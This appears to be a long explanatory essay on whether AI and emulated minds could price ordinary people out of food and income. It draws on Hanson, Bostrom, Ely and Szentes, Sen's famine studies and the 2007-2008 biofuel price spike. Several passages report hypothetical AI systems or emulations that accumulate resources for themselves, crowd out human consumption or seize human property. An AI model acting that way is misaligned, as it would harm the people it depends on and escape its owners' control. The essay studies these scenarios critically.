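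A company that reinvests everything is closer to what exists today. Korinek sees large technology companies as early examples, because they absorb resources and accumulate wealth while their shareholders have little control. They spent $20 billion on server farms in 2018 alone, according to the Darden article. But if a company reinvests its profits for ten years and then pays dividends, it has been saving for people. It behaves like Korinek's machines only if it never pays out, or if its owners reinvest everything it pays them.

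In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood consider an economy where a few people who already have nearly everything they want own the AI industry, and most of its returns go into expanding it. They model this as a single AI entity that owns all capital and spends a fixed share of its resources on its own goals. The more patient the entity is, the less it spends and the more it invests. They say the same model could describe AI systems that pursue resources for themselves, or a system that a government or charity runs for the public's benefit.

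A tenant faces the same rent whether the highest bidder is an independent AI, a company or an AI acting for a billionaire. But who the bidder is affects whether anyone will help the tenant pay. A billionaire can decide to give money away, and shareholders can demand dividends and spend them on other people's services.

Human ownership might not be enough, however, if owners cannot see what their machines are doing. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which people own all the companies and the entire fixed supply of electricity. Each machine's software determines how much of its output goes into new machines and how much into goods for people. If buyers can see exactly how a machine behaves, machines that put too much output into new machines sell at a low price and die out. If buyers have only imperfect information, a machine that diverts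 slightly too much is hard to tell from a good one. As the excess gets smaller, the price penalty shrinks much faster than the machine's advantage in multiplying. Slightly worse machines can therefore spread, followed by others that are slightly worse still. The only stable outcome is that machines make nothing but machines and human consumption falls to zero. The paper gives no time scale, and consumers in the model do little except own, sell and buy. The model also leaves out government inspection and any organised effort to shut the machines down when food starts to run out.

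## What would an economy of copied minds do to ordinary people?

The machines in Ely and Szentes's model own no property. The economist Robin Hanson has spent three decades studying a different case, in which the machines are emulations, or hypothetical software copies of human minds. Emulations could work, borrow, earn and bargain as people do, and they would be easy to duplicate. To make one, someone would scan a brain in fine detail and run a computer model of its cells and connections. The model would behave as the original person would.

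Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, assumed that engineers would be able to copy human brains into software before they could design human-level AI. Instead, software that nobody copied from a brain already does a lot of skilled work. But his paper is still the fullest account of a labour market in which anyone can copy a worker, and he is much more optimistic about ordinary people's prospects than his wage forecasts would suggest.

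### Copying a lawyer

Hanson's example is an emulated contract lawyer. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. The copy needs no childhood or law school, and it needs no savings because it can borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its fees.

Suppose the hardware for a copied lawyer costs $10,000, running it costs $10 a day, and lawyers earn $400 a day. Ignoring interest, the copy repays its loan in 26 days, so lenders will finance thousands more. As more copies compete for work, the daily fee drops to $30. The loan now takes 500 days to repay, which is still profitable if the hardware lasts several years. Copying stops only when the fee barely covers running costs and the loan. Before that happens, the fee falls below $25 a day, and a human lawyer who needs that much to live has to find other income.

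Most people would refuse to create copies for a life like that. Hanson replies that a few willing people are enough, provided there are too many of them to agree to keep wages up. If one capable lawyer will work for $15 a day, her copies can fill the whole profession. Lenders would look for people like her, because their copies are the most likely to repay. After many rounds of copying, most emulations would descend from the few people who valued life even when it was hard or short. Hanson says in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* that he expects most emulations to be copies of the best few hundred humans.

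### How fast would it happen?

*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) puts Hanson's argument into a standard growth model, which covers any machine that can do a person's work:

$$Y = A\,L^{\alpha}K^{\beta}M^{\gamma}, \qquad L = H + U$$

$H$ is human labour, $U$ the labour of machines intelligent enough to replace people, $M$ ordinary computers, which make workers more productive, and $K$ all other capital. While computers are expensive, nobody builds $U$ and wages rise with output per person. Once machine workers are worth building, competition between investors sets the wage at

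$$w = (I + d)\,P$$

where $P$ is the price of a computer, $I$ the interest rate and $d$ the rate at which computers are getting cheaper. The investor has to earn interest on the purchase and also recover the value it loses as cheaper models appear. If $I$ and $d$ hold steady, wages fall as fast as computer prices, which Hanson assumes halve every two years. Meanwhile the economy goes from doubling every 16 years to doubling every 18 months, because cheaper computers now mean a larger workforce.

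Hanson notes that people's incomes could still rise quickly if they kept a fixed share of all capital. Suppose the woman who earns $12,000 and needs $9,000 also has investments. She can spend $1,000 a year from them without reducing her share of the world's capital.

| Years after machines start replacing workers | Wages | Investment income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $12,000 | $1,000 | $13,000 |
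| 1 | $8,500 | $1,600 | $10,100 |
| 2 | $6,000 | $2,500 | $8,500 |
| 3 | $4,200 | $4,000 | $8,200 |
| 4 | $3,000 | $6,300 | $9,300 |
| 6 | $1,500 | $16,000 | $17,500 |

For just over two years she can't cover her costs, but soon after that she is richer than she has ever been. If she had started with $1,250 from investments instead of $1,000, she would never have had a shortfall. With no investments, she drops below subsistence after ten months and stays there. The table also holds food and housing prices constant. This is optimistic, because by year six the economy is sixteen times as large and demand for her flat may well have risen.

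Wages can recover in the model if the owners of capital want some services that only people can provide. In Hanson's example, human labour's exponent $\alpha$ falls from 0.25 to 0.05 instead of to zero, and output doubles every 27 months. If $\alpha$ fell overnight, the woman's wage would drop to $2,400 and take more than four years to get back to $9,000.

*The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson's book about emulations, suggests that the economy might double every few weeks and uses one month as its working figure. Hanson points out that a 3D printer can already print about half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could copy itself in about five weeks. He also argues that farming economies grew far faster than foraging ones, and industrial economies far faster still, so another jump of similar size would bring the doubling time to between a week and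 a month.

The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing the book for Econlib (2016), calls this its "single craziest claim". He expects hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning rules to shortages of key natural resources, and says he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the growth rate. Hanson answered that people could have said the same before farming or industry, and that those obstacles were eventually overcome. Caplan replied, also for Econlib, that monthly doubling requires overcoming an accelerating series of obstacles, not just some.

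Caplan has the stronger argument here. Emulations might think a thousand times faster than people, but they would still have to wait for concrete to set. Hanson's record on dates is also some reason for caution. In the 2001 paper he cited a projection, with large uncertainties, that the economy would start doubling every year or two from around 2025, but doubling still takes well over a decade. Even without monthly doubling, though, people can run short of money, as the woman in the table does at the slower pace.

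### Small cities, large solar farms

Hanson expects emulations to crowd into a few very dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to people, "at least for a while". Being close together saves time, which matters a great deal to minds that typically run at a thousand times human speed. In the 1994 essay he imagines emulations with bodies 7 millimetres tall, billions of which could live in a single high-rise with enough power and cooling.

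These tiny bodies would take up little room themselves, but generating their power could still require a lot of land. Hanson estimates that each would use about 16 watts. At the solar yields used earlier, a billion of them would need about 330,000 hectares of panels. A trillion would need 330 million hectares, equal to a fifth of the world's cropland. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, reports that Hanson imagines clans with billions or even trillions of members each. Even if they lived far from people, they could bid for the same fields, unless they found better sources of power or used much less of it.

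### Why Hanson expects people to be rich

Hanson told MIT that all humans would have to retire quickly, though "collectively, humans are rich and get richer fast". People start out owning the land, companies and patents from which the new economy grows, so as a group they could live on the returns. But he accepts in the book that individuals without assets, insurance or charity could starve.

What happens to humans then depends on whether emulations would respect the property of people who no longer do anything useful. In the book, Hanson compares these people to pensioners. Workers today don't kill retirees and take their savings, partly because they have ties to them and partly because doing so would threaten the legal and financial system that everyone relies on. Emulations would expect to retire too. After perhaps a century of experience, they would become less able to compete and would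 move to slower, cheaper hardware. An emulation that helped to rob slow-thinking humans would therefore set a precedent for others to rob it once it retired.

Hanson's 1994 essay makes a related argument. Short people could in theory band together and kill all the tall people, but they don't, because another group, such as blond people, might be targeted next, and because some of their best friends are tall. Hanson adds that violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he advises against banishing emulations to space or the sea, treating them as property, or taxing them especially heavily.

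This argument fits badly with Hanson's later forecast, in which people live far from the emulations' cities. Minds that differ a thousandfold in speed would struggle to stay friends, so the argument would have to rest mainly on shared courts and banks. The warning about taxes is awkward too. Hanson would rather governments taxed emulations and compensated the losers than banned copying, but most emulations would earn little more than they cost to run. He concedes that, counted per copy, such a tax would take from the poor to pay the relatively rich.

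### Would the property stay safe?

Caplan agrees that people in Hanson's scenario would be "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge", much like a car company's shareholders, who don't assemble the cars. But he objects that emulations would live through millennia in a single human year, so many generations of them would have a chance to seize human property. If each generation had only a 0.5 per cent chance of doing so, he calculates, the chance per human year would be around 40 per cent.

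That figure requires about a hundred generations a year. At a thousand times human speed, with thirty years to a generation, there would be about 33 generations a year, and the risk of breakdown would be 15 per cent in one year and 28 per cent in two. The 0.5 per cent risk per generation is an illustration, but a legal system that is remarkably stable by historical standards could still break down within a few years of a person's life. At the same speed, a lawsuit that took a human court one year would last a thousand years for the copied minds on the other side.

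Hanson replied that he had meant to be less reassuring than Caplan took him to be. He had called a comfortable retirement "a reasonable hope", and had said he could tell readers little about what would happen after the era, which might last a year or two. Hanson did not dispute the calculation, and Caplan asked him again whether it was wrong. Caplan doubts that emulations would rebel, because he expects their makers to copy the most docile people they can find.

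The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), is less sure that people would stay rich, even without a rebellion. One chapter covers what he calls multipolar outcomes, in which many AI systems compete and none takes over. *Superintelligence 17*, an online reading-group guide, summarises his starting point, which is close to Hanson's: wages fall to about the price of a machine substitute, capital earns all the income, and people who own capital become very wealthy. Even a tiny holding could grow into a fortune, but Bostrom notes that many people have no wealth to start from.

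Bostrom then asks whether human investors could earn the same returns as machines. A highly skilled machine might earn more on its capital than a less skilled person. People's share of the economy would then shrink towards zero, as it does when machines save more than people, even if people grew richer in absolute terms. If people could rely on machines to manage their savings faithfully and at no cost, they would earn the same returns as the machines. So he thinks the security of a pension depends partly on whether people can solve the technical problem of controlling what their AI systems do.

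He also considers a much poorer future, in which most people "eke out a marginal living on their savings" while machines multiply around them. They might take drugs to stunt their growth so that they need less food. *Superintelligence 18*, the next instalment of the guide, calls this unlikely. It argues that people with some capital would do quite well unless they lost much of it to theft or trickery, or their population grew enormously.

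Human population growth is the least pressing of these dangers. Hanson cites the Hutterites, a religious group that averaged nine children per family for a century. At that rate a population doubles roughly every 13 years, far more slowly than either of his machine economies would. Bostrom's fear would be more reasonable over centuries, after economic growth had slowed, especially if everyone's children drew on a common fund.

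People could also lose their share without theft or large families. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) points out that industrialists started with far less wealth than landowners but overtook them, because factories earned more than land and were much easier to expand. AI could likewise create new kinds of capital that people's existing savings don't include. Suppose old investments make up 99 per cent of all wealth and double in value every 16 years, while new ones double every 18 months. After 15 years, the old investments have nearly doubled but make up only 16 per cent of the total.

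That would undermine the fixed share of capital that Hanson's model relies on. His essay's partial answer is to diversify early, for instance by trading some of one's future wages for shares in mutual funds. This works only if outsiders can buy into the new companies before most of the growth happens. Landowners might do better this time than they did against the industrialists, since a trillion emulations would need a lot of land for solar panels.

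### What if the workers are not copies of people?

The fall in wages does not depend on emulation, since Barnett reaches a similar conclusion without copied brains. If anything, ordinary AI makes the argument simpler, because a company can copy its software without first finding a lawyer willing to live on $15 a day. Hanson's model gives the same wage whether machines repay their own debts or an owner collects their earnings.

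The pensioner comparison applies less well to AI systems built from scratch. It assumes workers who remember human lives, have human friends and expect to grow old in some sense, and these systems might have none of those reasons to leave people's savings alone. Hanson said his case for integration also applies to any AI capable of wanting to revolt, but the protection of savings would then depend almost entirely on shared courts. An AI that wants nothing for itself, however, has no motive to rob pensioners, and the danger would come from its owners or from mistakes in its design.

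Hanson gives people the same advice for emulations as for other AI, which is to hold a diversified set of assets and to save more if they can't diversify. This doesn't help someone who already spends their whole wage on rent and food.

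## How have people starved while food was available?

People who spend most of their pay on food can starve within months if food prices rise much faster than wages. *Poverty and Famines* (Sen, 1981) argues that this happened in some of the worst famines of the twentieth century. Sen points out that some people can starve even where there is enough food for everyone.

His theory starts with a person's endowment, which is everything they own, including their ability to work. Their exchange entitlement is the range of bundles of goods they could get by selling or using that endowment, after taxes and any state benefits. They starve if none of those bundles contains enough food, unless somebody gives them some. A herder can starve because he loses his endowment, for instance when his cattle die. A barber can starve even though he still has his scissors and his skill, because customers stop coming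 or because a haircut buys less rice than before.

For someone who sells only one thing, the most food they can get is

$$F = \frac{q\,p}{p_f}$$

where $q$ is how much they sell, $p$ is its price and $p_f$ is the price of food. Near the town of Bolpur in Bengal, a male farm labourer earned 0.37 rupees a day in December 1941, when a kilogram of rice cost 0.15 rupees, so a day's pay bought 2.5 kilograms. In May 1943 he earned 0.50 rupees but rice cost 0.84, so a day's pay bought 0.6 kilograms. If his family needed 1.5 kilograms a day, he had once had a kilogram's worth of pay to spare. Now he could afford two fifths of what they needed, although his pay had risen by 35 per cent. On days without work he could afford nothing.

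A sharecropper, who farms someone else's land for part of the crop, might be as poor as the labourer in a normal year. But he gets his income in rice, so his family can eat it whatever the price.

### Bengal in 1943

In 1942, Bengal was a province of British India near the front line of the war with Japan. Japan's conquest of Burma that year cut off a source of rice, and in October a cyclone, floods and a crop disease damaged the main winter harvest. In Calcutta, the wholesale price of a maund of rice (37 kilograms) rose from about 7 rupees in December 1941 to 14 a year later and 37 in August 1943. By October 1943, rice was reportedly selling for 105 rupees a maund in Dacca.

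The official inquiry estimated about 1.5 million deaths. History Ireland's *Demographic crisis* gives over two million. Sen estimates about three million, partly because he counts more of the deaths from the epidemics that followed.

Whether a family survived depended heavily on how it made its living. Sen reports a survey of five villages in the district of Faridpur:

| Occupation | Families made destitute | Families "wiped off" during 1943 |
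|---|---|---|
| Farm labourers | 52% | 40% |
| Artisans | 35% | 10% |
| Petty traders | 32% | 14% |
| Peasants and sharecroppers | 18% | 6% |
| Landlords | 0% | 0% |
| All families, including other occupations | 29% | 15% |

In a larger survey across Bengal, 9.6 per cent of fishing families became destitute between January 1943 and May 1944, the highest rate of any group, compared with 4.6 per cent of labourers' families and 1.3 per cent of peasants and sharecroppers. Officials had removed boats that could carry more than ten people, to keep them from a Japanese invasion force. Barbers suffered too, because by the summer of 1943 the price of a haircut bought less than a fifth as much rice as in December 1941.

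Sen calls the Bengal famine of 1943 a "boom famine". The government printed money to finance much of its war spending, and soldiers, builders and factory workers had more to spend on food. Employers and officials in Calcutta ran schemes that guaranteed food to more than a million workers and their dependants. In March the government began buying rice in the countryside at market prices to help feed the city, and prices there rose very steeply. Farmers and traders also held rice back, since its price had more than doubled in a year and they could borrow at about 7 per cent. Most farm labourers got no share of the war money. By October at least 100,000 starving and sick people had reached Calcutta, where some died in front of well-stocked food shops protected by the state.

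### Was there enough rice?

Sen estimates that Bengal's rice supply in 1943 was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years and 13 per cent higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. After he adds wheat and adjusts for population growth, supply per head is still about 9 per cent higher than in 1941. However, supply was low in 1941, and these figures imply that it was about 16 per cent below the five-year average. Nobody knows how much rice people had left over from earlier harvests at the start of 1943. Sen thinks stocks were probably not unusually low, because supply in 1942 had been exceptionally good.

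Some people at the time thought the shortage was much worse. Ó Gráda (2010), in *Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency*, reports that in February 1943 a Bengal minister put the year's rice production at 6.9 million tons against a requirement of 9.3 million, which would have been a shortfall of 26 per cent before imports and stocks. *The Bengal Famine*, a text on the economist Peter Bowbrick's website, says that fungus and root rot damaged the winter crop even more than the flooding did.

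Bowbrick (1986), in *How Sen's Theory Can Cause Famines*, objects that no group could have eaten enough extra food to leave millions of others starving. The arithmetic supports him, since five million newly prosperous people each eating a fifth more rice would use up the rations of only one million others. Bowbrick also accuses Sen of misrepresenting his sources in more than thirty places, and he was still making the case in *Toxic famine research and how it suppresses its critics* (2020).

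The authorities found little evidence that the rest of the rice had been hoarded. Ó Gráda describes two searches in the summer of 1943. In one, 2,850 officers visited 250,000 homes and businesses in Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah. The searches in the countryside found a little over 300,000 tons, about twelve days' supply for the province, and the Bengal government said almost none of it was surplus. Of 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering in July, only 43 involved rice. Ó Gráda adds that if traders had been hiding large stocks, prices should have fallen further when they sold them after the next harvest.

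Even a modest food shortage can kill millions if high prices push it onto the poor. Suppose 60 million people each need one ration of rice a day and supply falls 5 per cent short. Most people will get through the year if everyone eats 5 per cent less. But if everyone who can pay eats as much as before, the poor lose all three million missing rations, and six million people get half of what they need. Malthus described the same process in an 1800 pamphlet that Sen discusses. Dealers had raised the price of corn until it "excluded a sufficient number from their usual consumption" for the supply to last the year.

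More food from outside Bengal could have closed the gap, but governments kept much of it from arriving. Neighbouring provinces restricted food exports. In June 1943 a maund of rice cost about 30 rupees in one Bengal market and 6 rupees in a market in Sind, on the other side of India. Under an official plan, other provinces were to send Bengal 370,000 tons of rice over a year, but Bengal received 44,000 tons in the first seven months. The war cabinet in London, which needed ships for military operations, offered 50,000 tons of Australian wheat and 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley. By October, estimates of the shortage ranged from 655,000 to a million tons. In a later book, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The causes of the Bengal famine* (2015), Ó Gráda mainly blames a "lack of political will to divert foodstuffs from the war effort".

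This makes Bengal a weaker example of starvation by market forces than Sen's account suggests. There probably was a real shortage, and the searches make it unlikely that speculators hid enough rice to cause the famine. The size of the shortage is still disputed because the crop statistics are poor. But Sen's evidence on who died doesn't depend on those statistics. In the Faridpur villages, the famine wiped out labourers' families at six times the rate of peasants' and sharecroppers' families, which a bad harvest can't explain on its own. Economics and Poverty's *Famines and economics* describes the book's lasting contribution as the idea that famines can have several causes, one of which is a fall in the total food supply. Most of the critics' evidence also fits that idea.

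### Wollo, Bangladesh and Ireland

The Ethiopian famine of 1972–1974 killed between 50,000 and 200,000 people. The province of Wollo, where drought had ruined the crops, suffered most. Sen calculates that Ethiopia's total food output fell by at most about 7 per cent, even if the worst-hit districts produced nothing. In Dessie, Wollo's main grain market, no food crop on his list cost more than 10 per cent above its average for the previous three years. But Wollo's farmers had lost both the food they would have eaten and the income they might have used to buy more. Their animals were dying, and those they could still sell fetched less. Some food even left Wollo for Addis Ababa and Asmera, though probably not much.

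Wollo was short of food, so this was a famine without a food shortage only if we treat Ethiopia as a single market. Sen thinks that is reasonable because the main north–south highway ran through the worst-affected area, where hungry people stopped cars to ask for food. He concludes that traders could have brought grain in but had no reason to, since few people there could pay for it. Wollo therefore resembles the earlier example of the woman whose pay fell while prices stayed the same.

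In Bangladesh in 1974, poor people's incomes fell while food prices rose. The country had more grain per head that year than in any other year from 1971 to 1975. In Mymensingh, one of the three districts with the worst famine, rice production was 22 per cent higher than the year before. But floods came during the months when farms normally hired the most workers. Between June and October the daily wage in Mymensingh fell by 31 per cent and the price of rice more than doubled, so a day's pay bought 70 per cent less rice. The official death toll was 26,000, but Sen cites an estimate of about a million deaths by January 1975.

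Prices rose partly because people expected a food shortage. The floods damaged the crop due for harvest that winter, and 1974 changes from a good year to a poor one in Sen's figures if that crop is counted instead of the previous winter's. Rice prices had also been rising sharply for months before the floods. The government could do little to bring them down, because it imported only 105,000 tons of grain in September and October, down from 550,000 in the same months of 1973. It was short of foreign currency, and the United States had threatened to stop food aid unless Bangladesh stopped exporting jute to Cuba.

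Owning land gave people a great deal of protection. About 9 per cent of rural households owned five acres or more, according to a survey of eight villages. Only one of the 788 households surveyed in the relief kitchens owned that much.

In Ireland, blight destroyed the potatoes that the poor lived on, and about a million people died in the late 1840s. Sen quotes the historian Cecil Woodham-Smith, who wrote that "huge quantities of food were exported from Ireland to England" while people starved. Those exports are the clearest example of food being shipped away from hungry people to customers who could pay. By 1847, however, Ireland imported far more grain than it exported.

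British officials in India expected trade to bring food to the hungry. In 1812 the governor of Bombay refused to send food to famine-stricken Gujarat, citing Adam Smith's case for leaving such matters to the market. During the Orissa famine of 1865–1866, a commissioner was disappointed that the "urgent demand" had not led private traders to bring more grain. Sen replies that Smith's argument is about demand from people with money. A starving person with nothing to sell adds nothing to that demand, so grain may well go to a richer district where nobody is hungry.

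### How far the comparison with AI goes

People in these famines starved largely because others had a legal right to the food and they did not. Those with only their labour to sell were especially at risk. Economic models often exclude this possibility by assuming that everyone could survive on what they own without trading. Sen quotes the economist Tjalling Koopmans on this assumption and says that most people in modern societies do not meet it. A peasant with enough good land might, but a factory worker would not. Restrepo's imaginary zone without AGI depends on a similar assumption. Even owning land may not be enough if the crops fail, as they did for Wollo's farmers.

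Sen acknowledges that his theory works badly where people take food by force. His example is the Chinese province of Szechwan in the 1920s, where invading soldiers carried off grain and the troops who replaced them took what was left. The theory also takes the law as given, and in Bengal the law itself caused some of the harm. Officials removed about 40,000 tons of rice from coastal districts to keep it from the Japanese, and also took rice from mills and warehouses around Calcutta. A government in London that Bengalis could not vote out made the decisions about shipping. Bengal is therefore poor evidence for what markets would do in peacetime under a government that depended on the votes of the hungry.

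The famines also ended. In May 1943, the Bolpur labourer's daily pay bought 24 per cent as much rice as in December 1941. It bought 79 per cent as much by December 1943 and 65 per cent in January 1944. In Bangladesh, a day's pay bought 44 per cent as much rice in October 1974 as in December 1973, and 59 per cent as much two months later. Prices fell as new crops came in, and farmers needed workers again. After full automation, machines would bring in the harvest, so a good crop might make food cheaper without giving anyone their job back. Relief lasting months might have saved most famine victims, but people whose work had permanently lost its value would need another income for the rest of their lives.

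That income should be easier to find in a rich economy. Ó Gráda calculates that even a normal harvest in Bengal provided only about a pound of rice a day, less than 2,000 calories, for each adult man or the equivalent. That left little to spare in a bad year. An economy run by machines could have an enormous surplus, though its owners or governments might not share it.

In one respect, the danger may be greater than it was in these famines. Bowbrick's objection works because people who get richer soon stop eating more rice, which limits how much they can take from everyone else. In Korinek's model, machines keep multiplying as long as another one pays for itself, so their demand for land and energy could grow far beyond what people would consume. Cars that run on crop-based fuel are a closer parallel to these machines than Calcutta's factory workers are, because cars can burn much more grain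 than their owners could eat, and by 2007–2008 they were burning a lot of it.

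## How far did turning crops into fuel price people out of food in 2007–2008?

Governments in Europe and the United States began promoting fuel made from crops in the 2000s, hoping to import less oil, cut carbon emissions and help farmers. A 2003 EU directive called on member states to replace 5.75 per cent of the fossil fuel used in transport with biofuels by 2010. A 2005 American law required fuel companies to use 7.5 billion gallons of renewable fuel a year by 2012. A second law, in 2007, raised the target to 36 billion gallons by 2022, including 15 billion gallons of conventional biofuel, in practice maize ethanol. As the World Bank economist Mitchell (2008) describes in *A Note on Rising Food Prices*, American companies that blended ethanol into petrol also received a tax credit of 51 cents a gallon, while a 54-cent tariff protected them from Brazil's cheaper sugar-cane ethanol.

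In the 2007/08 crop year, American distillers used about 81 million tonnes of maize, a quarter of the country's crop. Mitchell calculates that ethanol took 70 per cent of the growth in world maize production between 2004 and 2007. This maize replaced only around 4 per cent of American petrol, according to *Another Volley in the Battle over Biofuels* (2008), a blog post from the think tank CGD. The price of a bushel of maize rose from about $2 in 2006 to almost $8 in 2008. The prices of rice, wheat and soybeans rose by similar amounts, as Roberts and Schlenker (2010) note in *Identifying Supply and Demand Elasticities of Agricultural Commodities*.

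### Why burning 5 per cent of the grain matters

In 2009 American fuel companies had to blend about 11 billion gallons of ethanol into petrol. Roberts and Schlenker estimate that making it from maize takes 5 per cent of the calories in the world's maize, wheat, rice and soybeans. Those calories could feed about 350 million people for a year at 2,000 calories a day. A year of one person's calories makes 31 gallons of ethanol, which takes a car about as far as 21 gallons of petrol.

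Roberts and Schlenker use a simple formula for the effect on prices:

$$\frac{\Delta p}{p} \approx \frac{d}{\beta_s - \beta_d}$$

Here $d$ is the share of calories that goes into fuel, and $\beta_s$ and $\beta_d$ are the percentage changes in what farmers produce and in what people and livestock consume when prices rise by 1 per cent. *Identifying Agricultural Demand and Supply Elasticities* (Berry, Roberts and Schlenker, 2012) puts $\beta_s$ at 0.11 and $\beta_d$ at −0.05. With $d$ at 0.05, prices rise by 0.05/0.16, or about 31 per cent. Farmers then produce 3.4 per cent more, and people and livestock consume 1.6 per cent less. That 1.6 per cent is as much as 110 million people would eat, although some of the reduction comes from people eating less meat.

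Farmers can't plant more mid-season. If $\beta_s$ is zero, the formula gives a price rise of 100 per cent unless stored grain fills the gap. In 2007 there was little grain to spare. Baffes and Haniotis (2010), in *Placing the 2006/08 Commodity Price Boom into Perspective*, report that stocks of several crops had fallen, relative to use, to their lowest levels since the early 1970s.

The formula also assumes that fuel companies buy the same amount of maize whatever it costs. A legal requirement has roughly this effect, so when prices rise, everyone else has to buy less, and the poor cut back most. Lazear told the US Senate (*Testimony of Edward P. Lazear*, 2008) that a typical American spends slightly less than 14 per cent of their budget on food, while Africans living on less than a dollar a day may spend 70 per cent. World food prices had risen by 43 per cent in the year to March 2008. If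 local prices had risen as much, someone who spent 70 cents of each dollar on food would have needed the whole dollar to buy the same food. American shop prices for food rose by only 4.5 per cent, because Americans pay mostly for processing, marketing and service.

Lazear, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, doubted that the law drove ethanol production. Officials expected the country to supply 9.15 billion gallons in 2008, more than the 9 billion the law required, because ethanol was profitable anyway at that year's oil prices. *The Role of Demand for Biofuel in the Agricultural Commodity Price Spikes* argues instead that government policies drove most of the demand and that making ethanol from maize had been mostly uneconomic in the years before the paper was published.

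The tax credit may explain part of the disagreement. A bushel of maize makes about 2.6 gallons of ethanol, so the credit was worth $1.33 a bushel, two thirds of the 2006 price of maize. Lazear did not estimate the effect of subsidies and tariffs. The law probably created much of the demand, but partly by making ethanol profitable, so distillers could pay more for maize when oil became more expensive.

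### Estimates from 3 to 75 per cent

Researchers reached very different estimates of how much biofuels contributed, largely because they measured different things. Rosegrant (2008), in *Biofuels and Grain Prices*, used a model of world farm trade, while Collins (2008), in *The Role of Biofuels and Other Factors*, compared farm costs with American food bills.

| Estimate | Prices | Period | Effect of biofuels |
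|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell | World food index | January 2002 to June 2008 | 70–75% of the rise, with linked effects |
| Rosegrant | Maize, after inflation | 2000 to 2007 | 39% of the rise |
| Rosegrant | All grains, after inflation | 2000 to 2007 | 30% of the rise |
| Lazear | Maize | Year to March 2008 | About a third of the rise |
| Lazear | World food index | Year to March 2008 | 3% of the rise |
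| Collins | Feed grains and oilseeds | 2006/07 to 2008/09 | 60% of the rise |
| Collins | American food spending | Two to three years | Spending 1.8% higher |
| Roberts and Schlenker | Four staple crops | Lasting effect of the 2009 requirement | Prices 20–30% higher |

Mitchell starts with a 130 per cent rise in food prices. He attributes 15 to 20 percentage points of it to more expensive energy and fertiliser, and about 20 to the weak dollar. He attributes most of the rest to biofuels and their consequences, including low stocks, speculation and export bans. He calls this approach ad hoc. Its weakness is that he ends up blaming biofuels for price rises due to any cause he missed or underestimated.

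Mitchell does have reasons for dismissing the main alternative explanations. Grain consumption in developing countries was growing slowly, and good harvests elsewhere more than made up for drought in Australia and poor crops in Europe. His best evidence is that between 2001 and 2007, farmers in the eight largest wheat exporters (counting the EU as one) planted an extra 8.4 million hectares of rapeseed and sunflowers, mostly on land that could have grown wheat. He calculates that if they had grown wheat there, world wheat stocks would have been almost as large in 2007 as in 2001, instead of falling by nearly half.

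Rice is the hardest case to classify, because fuel companies didn't use it. Its price almost tripled between January and April 2008, although production and stocks had hardly changed. Mitchell argues that biofuels helped make wheat expensive, which worried governments about grain supplies in general. India banned rice exports in October 2007, other countries also restricted exports, and some importers bought more. He counts all of this towards his 70 to 75 per cent, but one could equally blame the governments that imposed the bans. Rosegrant, whose model ends in 2007, before the worst of the panic, attributes 21 per cent of the rise in rice prices to biofuels.

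Lazear's 3 per cent is low for other reasons. It covers only one year's growth in maize ethanol and leaves out biodiesel, which the EU makes mainly from rapeseed oil. It also measures the effect on an index that gives maize little weight and includes seafood, oranges and bananas. Neither his figure nor Mitchell's is a good guide to how the price of a poor family's staple food changed.

Roberts and Schlenker have the most convincing method. Prices affect how much people grow and eat, and vice versa, so cause and effect are hard to separate. They get round this by using unusually good and bad harvests since 1961, which they attribute mostly to the weather. A bad harvest reduces supply without changing how much people want to eat, so the resulting changes in price and consumption show how buyers respond. It also runs down stocks and raises the price farmers expect next year, so the next planting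 shows how farmers respond. They estimate a price rise from ethanol of about 30 per cent, or 20 per cent if a third of the calories in the crops used to make it return to the food supply as animal feed, a by-product.

Derek Headey, an economist at the same institute as Rosegrant, questions some of this in *Comments on "Identifying Agricultural Demand and Supply Elasticities"*. He points out that poor harvests can have economic causes, as may have happened in Argentina, where wheat yields fell by about 20 per cent during the financial crisis of 2000–2002. He also shows that measuring the growth in biofuel demand another way raises the estimated price increase from 30 to 42 per cent, though this method relies on categories that may include other uses of grain. By the same method, growing demand for animal feed would have raised prices by 35 per cent. The estimate is for the level at which prices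 eventually settle, whereas panic buying and export bans may explain more of a sudden spike.

Even researchers who agreed on the size of biofuels' effect could attribute very different shares of the price increase to them. Suppose maize goes from $2 to $8 and biofuels make it 30 per cent more expensive than it would otherwise be. Adding biofuels to the original price raises it by 60 cents, a tenth of the $6 increase. Removing biofuels from the final price lowers it by $1.85, almost a third of the increase. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the effects of biofuels and the other causes multiply rather than add.

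Baffes and Haniotis later concluded that the effect of biofuels "has not been as large as originally thought" and that the link between energy and food prices probably mattered most. They also suspected that investment funds contributed to the spike. But biofuels are part of the link between energy and food prices, because distillers can pay more for maize when oil is expensive, so oil and biofuels aren't entirely separate explanations.

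Food prices fell sharply in the financial crisis of late 2008, even though the American ethanol requirement rose from 9 billion gallons to about 11 billion in 2009. The requirement therefore can't explain the spike by itself, and Roberts and Schlenker also think other factors probably mattered more. Biofuels most likely made staple crops 20 to 30 per cent more expensive for as long as the demand lasted, and left so little grain in store that bad weather and export bans did more damage than they normally would have.

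### Who went hungry, and who gained

Rosegrant lists food riots in Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Haiti, Indonesia, Senegal and Somalia. Under pressure to act, some governments banned food exports, which protected their own people but made food more expensive for importing countries.

How many people went hungry is uncertain. IFP's *How Biofuel Mandates Raise Food and Energy Prices* (2022), a critical report by an American think tank, says the crisis left 75 million more people facing starvation. This figure is probably too high. The FAO changed its methods in 2012 and concluded that hunger had risen less during the crisis than it first thought. Headey points out that many governments partly shielded their markets from world prices, so local prices often rose less. The 75 million also includes people affected by every cause of the crisis, and biofuels would account for only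 part of that total.

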